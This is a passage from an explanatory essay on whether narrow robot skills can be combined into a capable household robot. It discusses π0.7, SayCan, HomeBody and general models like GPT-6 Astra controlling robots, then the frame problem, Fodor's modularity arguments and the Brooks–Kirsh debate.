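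The reversed fridge task is the best evidence for recombination in the π0.7 experiments. The most similar recordings would lead the robot to do the wrong thing, so copying them cannot explain success. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, although it needed the generated goal pictures to do well. The parts of the task were probably familiar, since the training data included instructions to put food in a fridge, but the robot had to combine them in an order that went against its training.

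Physical Intelligence also tried removing data, though not the air fryer recordings specifically. It trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on new short tasks than the other. This suggests variety matters more than quantity. But the most varied recordings are also the most likely to include something close to a test task, so the experiment doesn't rule out that this resemblance explains the difference.

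The dispute also applies to learning from demonstrations. Generalist itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes NVIDIA's Jim Fan as cautiously optimistic about GEN-1.5, but he warns that success depends on how far the new task is from the training data. Skild argues that competing systems have mostly handled tasks that are short or already in their training data, but it doesn't explain how it checked that its own tasks were absent from its own training data.

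Outside researchers could better determine whether a model recombines what it knows if they could search its training data. Ma and colleagues published the human video used to train Open-HumanWAM, so others can look for scenes that resemble its test tasks. The main results for π0.7, GEN-1.5 and S1 come from the companies that built them.

### Are these still narrow skills?

Even if π0.7 recombines what it has learned, it may not support the original idea of joining narrow machines. In the four-machine laundry, connecting the folding machine to the storing cart with a conveyor belt doesn't change what either can do, so the folding machine still can't handle drawers and the cart still can't handle sleeves. In π0.7, the weights used to fold a shirt were also trained on recordings of fridges, mugs and trash bags, so nobody could remove the folding skill and sell it as a separate part.

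Narrow tasks also contribute to π0.7 through its training data. Most of its robot recordings show a particular job, and some come from specialists that were trained to do only one thing. The specialists' recordings helped produce a single model that could do all their jobs. Narrow abilities did add up in this case, but through shared training rather than by running the specialists one after another. The experiment tested whether the recordings helped with jobs the specialists already did, but not whether they helped with new ones.

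Training one model on many tasks is not enough by itself to make it recombine what it knows, since the RoboCombine model that learned whole sequences mostly failed at new ones. π0.7 may have done better because it was trained with individual steps labeled, so a coach or high-level policy can put them in a different order. The steps share one network but can still be reordered, which is a useful feature of the chain.

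Someone still has to choose the order, and in the longer tests that was usually a person:

| Test | What was new | Where the order came from |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folds a shirt with UR5e arms | The robot | Familiar from training |
| π0.7 loads an air fryer | The job, unless the DROID clip counts | A coach, or a policy trained on the coaching |
| GEN-1.5 opens a pouch and takes out money | The link between two tasks | The person who chose the demonstrations |
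| S1 pots a plant | The job, according to Skild | The person in the video |

In these tests, the robots could often carry out combinations that their developers had not deliberately trained, which supports part of the recombination claim. The tests provide much less evidence that a robot can find a useful combination on its own. π0.7 didn't finish loading the air fryer when it had neither a coach nor a policy trained on coaching.

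Commercial users also still turn the general model back into specialists. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other developers, who can train them further for their own robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual process as collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it and using its failures to decide what to record next. An inside-out garment is one of the company's examples of a problem this process has to handle. Its partners include Weave, which makes the Isaac folding robots.

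## What changes when a general model chooses the skills?

In π0.7's longer tests, a person usually worked out the order of the steps. A general-purpose language model could replace that person, since its training text describes almost every household job. But a plan that suits a person may be useless to a robot. If someone spills a drink and asks for help, a language model might suggest vacuuming it up, even if the robot can't use a vacuum cleaner.

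*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, an early solution from Google. SayCan limits the language model to skills the robot already has and estimates whether each would work at that moment.

### How SayCan picks a skill

Each skill has a short description, such as "open the dryer". The language model estimates how likely that description is to be the right next step for the owner's request. A separate network uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two:

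score = p(right next step) × p(success now)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, adds it to the record of steps taken and scores every skill again. It stops when "done" scores highest. The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

Suppose an owner asks the laundry robot to put away a blue shirt, which is clean and dry but still behind the closed door of the dryer. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

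| Skill | Right next step | Success now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the shirt | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Take the shirt out of the dryer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Open the dryer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Start the washing machine | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The robot would try to fold a shirt it can't reach if it used only the language model's scores, and would start the washing machine if it used only the success estimates, because that is the easiest thing to do. Opening the dryer has the highest product of the two, so the robot does that first. With the door open, the success estimate for taking out the shirt might rise to 0.85, and the robot would choose that skill next.

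The success estimate is a graded version of the initiation set, the states in which a skill can start. It helps the robot avoid starting a skill too early, but neither of SayCan's two numbers measures whether a skill will leave things in a good state for the next one. SayCan also runs the skill with the highest score even when every score is low. If the shirt had an inside-out sleeve and the robot had no skill for turning it, the robot would still run one of its other skills, which probably wouldn't help.

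Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the requests. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimate, only 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. The estimate helped most with requests that depended on what had already happened, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. It raised the share of correct plans for these requests from 18% to 64%.

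The language model caused about two-thirds of the errors. On long jobs it often stopped early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests such as one for a snack that isn't an apple.

### What replaced the scoring

SayCan scores every skill before each step, which takes many calls to the language model. *LLM-Planner* (2022) has the language model write out a plan instead, so it needs far fewer calls. The next year, Google researchers created RT-2 by further training a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output movements itself. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls RT-2 the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Many later robots use a language model to plan and a VLA to move.

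Current coordinators often plan one step at a time from a list of allowed actions. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) includes a prompt of this kind for a service robot in a home-navigation test. The model must choose exactly one action, such as going to a place or adjusting a light, and wait for the robot to carry it out before planning again. It can also indicate that it needs a person's help. The prompt doesn't require a numerical estimate of success, so the model has to predict what will work from the images and the record of past actions. Planning after each action gives the model a chance to correct a bad choice, but only if it can detect that the action failed.

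### Five skills in an unfamiliar kitchen

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, asked whether a robot with a capable enough coordinator still needs a VLA. Their system, from Caltech and Stanford, uses GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra calls skills directly on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The library contains five:

- Navigate: follow a planned route to a place on the map.
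- Pick: grasp an object that Astra selects in the camera image.
- Place: move the object to a chosen point and release it.
- Open drawer: hook the handle and walk backwards.
- Pick from drawer: reach into an open drawer and lift an object out.

The robot first explores the room, with Astra choosing where to go. It records video, depth images and laser scans, which Astra uses to build a simulated copy of the room. This copy and the stored images help Astra direct the robot to things its camera can no longer see. Each skill reports its outcome, so Astra can change the next step if something goes wrong.

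Huh and colleagues had the robot do two jobs in a kitchen it had never seen, without training a new policy. In one, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine that was out of sight in a drawer. The robot used its stored images to find the drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and discarded a carton.

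This is better evidence for part of the recombination claim than π0.7's air fryer test, because the coordinator worked out the order. Nobody told Astra to open the drawer before reaching for the medicine. But the researchers chose the jobs and the skills, and two demonstrations can't show how often the system fails. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the work took a long time, that the team greatly sped up one video, and that the robot did not rummage for things the way people often do when tidying. A laundry robot would need to do that to find a sock at the bottom of a full basket.

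### When Astra moves the arm itself

Some teams have gone further and removed the library of skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* emphasises computer use, software and science rather than robot control. But the week after the model's release, an OpenAI employee used it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and other people began testing it on robots.

The evaluation group RoboCurve connected Astra to two real arms. At every step, the model received images from three cameras and the positions of the arms. It output where each hand should go, how it should turn and how far its gripper should open, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with eight for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only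 two of 20. In many of the failures, it carried the piece close to the slot but couldn't complete the last few millimetres.

Direct control is also slow and can be expensive. NVIDIA measured an average of 18.56 seconds for each of Astra's decisions, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). That delay is acceptable when a towel is lying on a table, but too long when a shirt is sliding off it. The same article describes a test by the Chinese company SenseTime and its partners in which putting a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55. Simple jobs can be much cheaper. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) puts the cost of a RoboCurve run at $0.94 for Astra and $2.12 for Fable 5.1.

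In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways of using Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two. Each test had 20 scenes.

When Astra wrote a control program in advance, the robot succeeded 60% of the time on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. The program usually identified the correct object, but it failed on unusual shapes, such as clamps, because its instructions didn't cover them. When Astra instead chose from a set of fixed movements, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. When it controlled the hands directly, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, and each attempt cost about $5.

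The same model did much better on a harder task when it could adjust every movement, which suggests that the fixed movements held it back. However, Astra chose the fixed movements from text descriptions but used vision when it controlled the robot directly, so the difference in information may explain part of the gap. The test was also small, and the company that ran it sells services to AI developers.

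### Benchmark scores and newer models

News reports often cite two success rates for Astra on robots. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) traces both to NVIDIA's Astranomy project, which used a benchmark called RoboLab-120. Astra scored 66.3% when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which gave it tools and kept track of earlier steps. With Codex, vague instructions worked almost as well as standard ones. O'Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026) reports that the benchmark is simulated and that specialised robot models scored 51.0% on it.

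Even in simulation, general models don't outperform specialised policies at everything. On RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, four general models did better than specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. But 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that all four did worse than a specialised policy, Paimon, at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, the robot was already able to grip a pot by its handles, but the model recognised the pot and still chose an awkward grip until the researchers added an instruction to hold the handles.

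OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The robotics company XDOF tested the model on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, where it had an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) also reports that the new model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Clothes that arrive in a heap have to be unfolded before they can be folded, so this is progress on laundry.

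*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general models controlling a simulated Unitree G1. The models practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, and could keep their notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, with perfect scores on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

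Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. The company projects that the success rate would reach about nine in ten within a year if progress continues at its pace since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would reach about one in four.

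Playground also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots better than their coding ability would predict. It believes AI companies are training their models specifically for robot use. If so, these models are less of an alternative to specialised robot training than they appear, because their own training now includes some of it.

### OpenAI breaks up its robotics team

In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the researchers joined the company's main research team and the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to its larger applied division. OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to demonstrate one in 2027.

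OpenAI told Fortune that its researchers began the year expecting to build robot control on models such as Sora, its video generator. They changed course after general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem. On this view, controlling robots is another use for a general model, like software or legal work.

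The decision shows what OpenAI expects to work, but it is weak evidence that the approach will work. The company was also under pressure to cut costs. O'Shei cites MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who points out that companies working in factories collect physical data from each site that general datasets can't reproduce. Researchers Williams interviewed were divided. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could both reason and control movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton argued that Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes, and that robots would probably still need a small model on board in case the internet connection failed.

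### The same skills under different coordinators

Researchers can find out where a robot's generality comes from by keeping its skills the same and changing what chooses them. In SayCan, a good early comparison, Ahn and colleagues ran the same skills with two language models, PaLM and the smaller FLAN. They also tested the robot without a language model to plan the steps, by matching each request to the most similar command or sequence of commands.

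| What chose the skills | Correct plans | Requests completed | Completed requests as a share of correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to the nearest command | Not applicable | 9% | Not applicable |
| FLAN | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| PaLM | 84% | 74% | 88% |

The last column, which divides completed requests by correct plans, barely changes between the two models, as we would expect if the better model improved the choice of skills but not the skills themselves. Matching completed 60% of requests for a single skill but none of the others, so nearly all of this robot's ability to handle varied requests came from the language model.

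The table also gives a rough estimate for a human coordinator who always chose the right skills. That person would have completed about 88% of the requests in the mock kitchen instead of 74%, and about 74% in the real kitchen instead of 60%. These estimates are probably a little high, because many of the requests that PaLM planned badly were long ones, which are also harder to carry out. With perfect skills and PaLM's planning, the robot would have completed 84% in the mock kitchen and 81% in the real one. So in the real kitchen, better skills would have helped more than a better coordinator.

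A fixed list of skills can match a person on any job that its author foresaw. While everything goes well, a language model adds nothing to a list such as "unload, fold, store". When something goes wrong, a coordinator that can change the plan has an advantage, as MoMaStage had over a person's fixed list. The fixed list's bigger weakness is that someone has to write another one for each new job.

A robot with unreliable skills will often fail even when the model chooses the right ones. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, all 21 of its plans for drawer requests were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Robots in RoboCombine also usually failed, even when the researchers supplied the correct order and timing.

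The generality of such a robot therefore depends on both its coordinator, which largely determines how many different requests the robot can turn into sensible plans, and its skills, which determine how many of those plans it can carry out. Replacing a fixed list with a general model can greatly widen the range of jobs the robot attempts without making it any better at folding.

### Does a limited set of skills limit the coordinator?

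In a strict sense, the skills still limit what the robot can do when a general model chooses them. The reachable states are those the household might be in now, plus every state that some sequence of skills could produce from them. If the owner's goal is not among these states, no coordinator can reach it with those skills unless the world changes by itself or someone else helps. A better coordinator can only make better use of the reachable states.

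But R can be much larger than a list of skills suggests. HomeBody's pick and place skills work with any suitable object and release point, so with 20 objects and 10 places to put them, those two skills cover 200 errands. A capable coordinator can also use them for purposes their designers never considered.

Suppose the washing machine that stopped with water in the drum begins to leak, and a robot has HomeBody's five skills, a folding skill and a loudspeaker. A robot following a fixed list of tasks might try to fold clothes that are still locked in the machine. A general model could have it pick up towels, place them around the machine and tell the owner about the leak. A person choosing from the same skills would probably do much the same. Neither could clear the pump if that meant unscrewing a filter, because none of the skills includes turning a cap. The person could do it by hand, so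 a fair comparison has to limit people to the robot's skills.

Making the skills smaller and more adjustable can enlarge R. When Astra moves the hands directly, it has essentially one skill, "put the hand here, at this angle, with the gripper this far open". In principle, that covers most of what the arms can do, including unscrewing the filter. But the coordinator then has to make many more decisions and get each movement right. If every decision took 18.56 seconds, a job with 20 skill calls would need about six minutes of computing. If each skill became 15 small movements, the same job would need about an hour and a half. Astra's results with the puzzle piece also show that being able to command a movement doesn't guarantee making it accurately.

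Between these extremes, a general model can supervise a specialised one. In SenseTime's tests, a VLA succeeded 5.83% of the time when Astra only gave it subgoals. When the VLA proposed four possible actions and Astra reviewed them before the robot moved, success rose to 25.83%. The VLA needed no new training for this, so it could already produce better actions than it usually chose. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports 48% success for Astra combined with π0.5 on part of another benchmark, RoboDojo. Supervision adds to the cost, though. In an NVIDIA test, an attempt with Astra reviewing the actions cost $17.72.

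A coordinator can also complete tasks more often by learning about the robot's body. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a general model an explicit description of how the robot's parts move and what they can do, and updated the description as the robot gained experience. This raised completion on four real-robot tasks from 25% to 75% without changing the model's weights.

The limit is also less permanent if the system can add skills. NVIDIA's ASPIRE has a general model write control code, study the record of what went wrong and try again. It saves the corrections that work to a library for later tasks. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a humanoid that learns a new whole-body skill from an instruction and one video of a person, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent. The tasks tested on a real robot include picking up trash on the way to a sofa and carrying a box.

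R describes only what such a robot can do today. An owner could record a video of someone unscrewing the pump filter and let the robot practise, preferably before the skill is needed.

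## Can everything a capable person does at home be cut into narrow tasks?

A video of someone unscrewing the pump filter helps only if the owner thinks of the filter before it clogs. Anyone who wants to build a capable household robot out of narrow skills has to foresee a great deal, and the case for trying rests on an argument with three premises:

1. People can describe all household work in advance as a list of tasks.
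2. A narrow system can do each task on the list.
3. A fixed rule can settle which task comes next.

If all three premises are true, and the handoffs work, then a chain of narrow systems can do whatever a capable person does at home. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Philosophers and AI researchers have attacked all three, usually in arguments about minds rather than housework.

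### A sock, a pen and a blanket

Suppose someone has three loads of washing to do. In the first, a red sock has slipped inside a white pillowcase. In the second, a shirt has a pen in its pocket. The third is a blanket that smells of sour milk, and it belongs to a child who can't fall asleep without it. She goes to bed at seven, but it is already half past five and the washer-dryer needs three hours to wash and dry the blanket. A capable adult would handle all three loads without thinking of them as special tasks.

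McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into the same difficulty as in the pen example when they tried to describe a telephone call in formal logic. They had to state that a person who owns a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that could change, they might need m × n such statements, nearly all of them about facts that an action leaves unchanged. They called this the frame problem. A laundry robot with 10 skills and 50 facts to track could need 500 statements, including one that folding a shirt doesn't change the water temperature.

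The planning system STRIPS avoided most of this work by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed as its effects. Logicians have since refined the idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved. But a planner that relies on a short list of effects can still go wrong. If the loading skill's only listed effect is that the shirt is now in the drum, the planner will still record the pen as being in the bedroom when it is actually in the drum too, about to leak on the wash.

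The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), tells a story about the same mistake. A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each side effect as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while the robot is still listing the irrelevant ones.

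Dennett argues that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first checking whether each fact matters. Checking every pocket is easy once somebody has thought of pockets, but the designers have no general way to make the robot consider the pen and ignore the colour of the walls.

The sock also shows how hard it is to list every start condition for a task. McCarthy and Hayes had assumed that a person who looks up a phone number and dials it will get through. They then listed exceptions: the page might be missing, the caller might be blind, or the telephone company might have printed the wrong number. They could always think of more, so they couldn't exclude each one separately. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. In the laundry table at the start, washing requires one pile in the drum, detergent in the drawer and a shut door. All of these conditions can be met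 with a red sock in the pillowcase or a cat asleep in the pile.

### Do the complications multiply?

Suppose the household lists 20 complications, each of which can be present or absent in a given load. They can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A person who spent one minute deciding what the robot should do in each case would need about two years of nonstop work.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) that many complex systems are nearly decomposable. Over short periods their parts behave almost independently, and over longer ones each part depends on the others only through some total or average. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the air in each room soon reaches an even temperature, and neighboring rooms then affect each other only through their average temperatures.

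Most laundry complications seem to behave this way. The robot should take out the pen or the red sock whether or not the other is there. If none of the 20 complications interact, 20 rules are enough. If they interact only within five groups of four, each group has 16 cases, which makes 80 in total. Every complication takes time that could make the blanket late, but the robot only has to add up the minutes and compare the total with bedtime. McCarthy and Hayes similarly noted in passing that our knowledge of the world divides into aspects "with rather weak interaction".

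Some interactions are strong, though. One sensible rule might be to add bleach to stained whites, and another might be to add vinegar to towels that smell. A load of stained, smelly white towels would trigger both rules, and mixing bleach and vinegar gives off chlorine gas. Twenty complications form 190 pairs, so a careful person could check every pair in an afternoon. That would be enough if no danger depends on three complications at once.

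Near-decomposability therefore makes a known list of complications much easier to handle, but it can't add one that is missing from the list. McCarthy and Hayes suggested letting a program conclude that an action will normally work unless its stored facts indicate otherwise. This lets the robot start the wash without ruling out every conceivable disaster. But it still needs some way to learn that there is a cat in the drum, and if nobody thought of cats, it may have no skill that looks for them.

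Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank tried to capture everyday knowledge in stored stereotypes of familiar situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A laundry script would describe how laundry usually goes and some common variations. Dennett thought such systems worked well when events matched their stereotypes but recovered badly when they didn't. Their designers could add a response to each new mishap, as an engineer might add a sleeve-turning skill after the first ruined shirt. But each addition helps only if future mishaps resemble past ones, and the system has to wait for a person to add it.

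Dennett also asked whether "ensembles of routines, nicely integrated" might be enough for a person's more mindless activities, such as making a midnight snack. He left the question open at first, then gave a reason for doubt: people use routines too, but they have a deeper understanding to fall back on when a routine fails.

Defenders of the first premise can reply that capable people also accidentally wash pens. Dennett agrees that intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans. He suspects that they avoid disaster less by planning well than by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. A robot could therefore match a person with an incomplete list, as long as the gaps cause trouble about as rarely as a person's oversights do. The premise is false if "all household work" means every possible case, but it could be close to true for ordinary loads. How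 close depends on how often real homes produce something new, which none of these arguments establishes.

### Something has to check the conditions

Engineers have already built machines that wash and machines that fold, so the second premise looks fairly safe. But something has to check that the conditions for each narrow skill are met. Many washing machines can weigh a load and measure how cloudy the water is, but they can't tell that a white cardigan is wool, that oily rags could catch fire in the dryer, or that the paint on a T-shirt is a picture a four-year-old made and wants to keep.

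Washing the T-shirt is a narrow task, but knowing whether to wash it takes some knowledge of children, paint and what people value. If this check requires general judgement, a robot with a narrow washing skill still needs that judgement before it starts the wash.

Adding a second narrow system to do the checking may not help, because that system will have its own conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this kind of problem leads to a regress, because a program can recognise a context only by picking out its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. For example, paint on most clothes is dirt, but on this one it is a picture, unless the child made the mess while fighting with her brother, in which case it is dirt again.

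One practical way to stop the regress is to find an easily detected cue that accompanies the condition. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) gives the example of a robot that recognises doors from two opposite corners. The cue works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody introduces a new kind of door. A family could sew a machine-readable tag into each garment, giving its fabric and safe washing temperature. The robot would then keep the cardigan out of the hot wash without knowing anything about wool, but the tag would hold no information about the horse.

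Another approach is to make fewer conditions matter. If the robot washes everything in cold water on a gentle programme, the red sock and the cardigan become much less of a risk, but the bedding doesn't get as clean. The robot can also set aside anything it can't classify and leave it for the owner.

These are all good engineering, and many households would accept them, but they weaken the argument's conclusion. A capable person can work in a house where the clothes aren't tagged, and can wash the sheets hot. If the robot puts the painted T-shirt aside for its owner, the owner still supplies the judgement that the narrow systems were meant to replace.

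### Can a fixed rule decide what comes next?

Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) contains the best-known argument against claims like the third premise. Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, believed that the mind has modules for perception and language, but that the central processes behind belief and decision are not modular.

In his view, the most important mark of a module is that it is informationally encapsulated, meaning that it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the system that produces the appearance can't use the measurement.

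Fodor argued that an encapsulated system, one that can't reach most of what a person knows, can't decide what to believe. Deciding what to believe is "isotropic", meaning that anything the person knows might turn out to be relevant. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, for example on which explanation is simplest overall. Since central thought decides what to believe, Fodor concluded that it isn't a module.

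A fixed list that chooses the next laundry task is encapsulated in much the same way. Suppose it consults four facts: whether the basket is full, the drum is empty, the table is clear and the drawer has enough room. It will start washing the blanket at half past five, however close that is to the child's bedtime. Its author can add bedtime as a fifth fact, but the next day the water company may shut off the supply at six, and the day after that the baby next door may have just fallen asleep against the wall that shakes during the spin cycle. The author would have to know in advance which facts could ever matter to laundry, and Fodor claims that no boundary separates those facts from the rest.

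A computer can search an enormous store of facts very quickly, but something still has to determine what to search for. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem gives the example of a web search for "banana" and "mandolin". A search engine finds the pages that mention both words almost at once, but somebody had to think of combining them. Similarly, a robot doing the laundry can easily look up facts about the neighbours' baby, but the hard part is realising that a spin cycle gives it a reason to look.

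Fodor took this as a fundamental barrier to explaining central thought as computation. That conclusion now looks too strong, because general models such as GPT-6 Astra are computer programs and can often pick out the relevant fact in a situation nobody listed for them. Fodor's objection still applies to a fixed rule that uses only a short list of facts chosen by its author. The models' success supports the third premise only if "fixed rule" also includes any program that doesn't change while it runs, such as a language model whose training has finished. The premise is far more plausible under that broad definition, but the chain then contains a general part, so the argument no longer shows that narrow systems alone add up to a general one.

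### Minds made of specialists

Some theorists believe that the human mind consists entirely of specialised parts. If they are right, people are evidence that such parts can add up to general ability.

Minsky defended such a view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a collection of simple agents, none of which thinks. A child's ability to build a tower of blocks might come from an agent called Builder, which only switches on other agents that begin the tower, add blocks and decide when to stop. Adding a block requires further agents that find, grasp and place it. The group as a whole can build towers, though no single agent in it can.

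This picture is attractive to anyone hoping to combine narrow machines, such as the four for laundry, into a capable robot. But Minsky thought the agents had to be joined in particular ways, and *The Society of Mind* sketches how a mind might work without giving evidence that one does work that way. Builder, his agent for stacking blocks, is also much like a fixed list of steps. It makes it easy to understand how a child builds a tower, but it is harder to explain what switches Builder off when the child smells smoke.

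The philosopher Peter Carruthers made a more detailed case in 2006. One of his arguments, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that complex living things can evolve only if natural selection can change their parts separately, so a complex mind should have separable parts. Critics reply that many biological traits can't change separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental mechanisms that make the body symmetrical.

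Carruthers also argues from the limits on computing. A brain doesn't have time to consult everything it knows, so he concludes that each of its systems must be cut off from at least some of the information held elsewhere. Richard Samuels, another philosopher, points out that this doesn't follow, because a system can have access to all of that information without consulting all of it each time. A laundry robot's coordinator, for example, could have access to the family calendar but check it only on the few occasions when it had a reason to.

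Carruthers can avoid Fodor's argument because he defines modules more loosely. His modules may use some outside information, though not all of it, and a module doesn't have to deal with only one subject. This looser definition makes his theory much less useful to someone building a chain of narrow robot tasks. A mind made of his modules could include parts that are broader than any narrow skill, so even if he is right about people, it doesn't follow that machines that only wash or only fold can add up to anything similar.

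Samuels also doubts that many specialised problem-solvers would necessarily do better than a few general ones with a library of specialised programs. The second design resembles HomeBody, in which a general model chose from five skills.

A proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars comes closer to what the chain needs. In their account of the brain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, many specialized processes run at the same time, each within its own field, and no central system searches everything for what is relevant. The relevant results enter a workspace that all the processes can use. In a laundry robot, one program might track the family's bedtimes, another the water supply and a third the noise next door. The workspace could then hold "blanket needed at seven" and "wash takes three hours" together, although neither fact came from the program that runs the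 washing machine.

This design answers part of Fodor's objection, because the system can use information that no single specialist has. The design doesn't help if none of the specialists covers the relevant fact. The designers also still need some way to decide which contributions enter the workspace, and if that takes general judgement, they haven't removed the need for it by dividing the work among specialists.

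### Brooks's insects and Kirsh's tea

Rodney Brooks, whose layered robots worked without a stored list of steps, questioned whether robots need much central thought. In "Intelligence without representation" he argued that a robot can manage without an internal model of the world because it can look at the world itself. A robot doing laundry can tell from a full basket that it's time to start a wash, and from a damp shirt that the drying hasn't finished. If the room contains the information, the coordinator doesn't have to search through everything the robot knows.

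Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, describes Brooks's challenge as the suggestion that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he takes it seriously. He compares the activities that suit Brooks's approach to a jigsaw puzzle. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking or trying, and a correctly placed piece never stops a later one from fitting. Players don't have to plan ahead, but they need to know where to look.

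Some laundry tasks are like this. A robot that picks dirty clothes off the floor can start with any sock, and picking up one never makes it impossible to pick up the next. But Kirsh argues that the approach works only if the robot can sense enough cues from where it is, and if acting on them causes no irreversible harm later. Loading a washing machine can fail the second condition, because a wool jumper fits through the door but a hot wash can shrink it permanently.

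Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that local cues can't settle. All of them turn up in housework:

| Kind of activity | Example from the laundry |
|---|---|
| Predicting what other people will do | Guessing whether a teenager will want the football shirt tonight |
| Preparing for events beyond the senses | Keeping the sheets indoors because rain is forecast |
| Using advice or a method from elsewhere | Washing a tablecloth "the way we did Grandma's" |
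| Solving a problem | Rearranging a full drawer to fit one more stack |
| Creating something | Turning an odd sock into a puppet |

His own household example is making tea. Simple control systems may be able to pour and stir, but somebody first has to work out how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups, water and biscuits. Arranging the plates on the tray depends on how many are still to come, how well they stack, and how steady the load has to be on the way to the parlour, which can't all be worked out from a single cup or plate.

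Brooks's side could answer that consulting memory and reasoning about it take too long for most actions. Kirsh's counterexample is speech, in which people choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds. They must use concepts to do this, so thought can be fast enough to guide action.

The 97% figure can also mislead, because a small share of activity can matter a great deal. Suppose 97% of an hour's laundry is gripping, carrying and folding that needs no concepts. The other 3% is less than two minutes, but that is long enough to make the mistake of putting the blanket in the wash at half past five. Brooks could be right about most of a household robot's moment-to-moment activity, and the owner could still need something else to manage the day. Kirsh thought that people spend most of their lives doing this kind of management, where their immediate surroundings limit their options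 but don't determine which one to choose.

### What if somebody did list everything?

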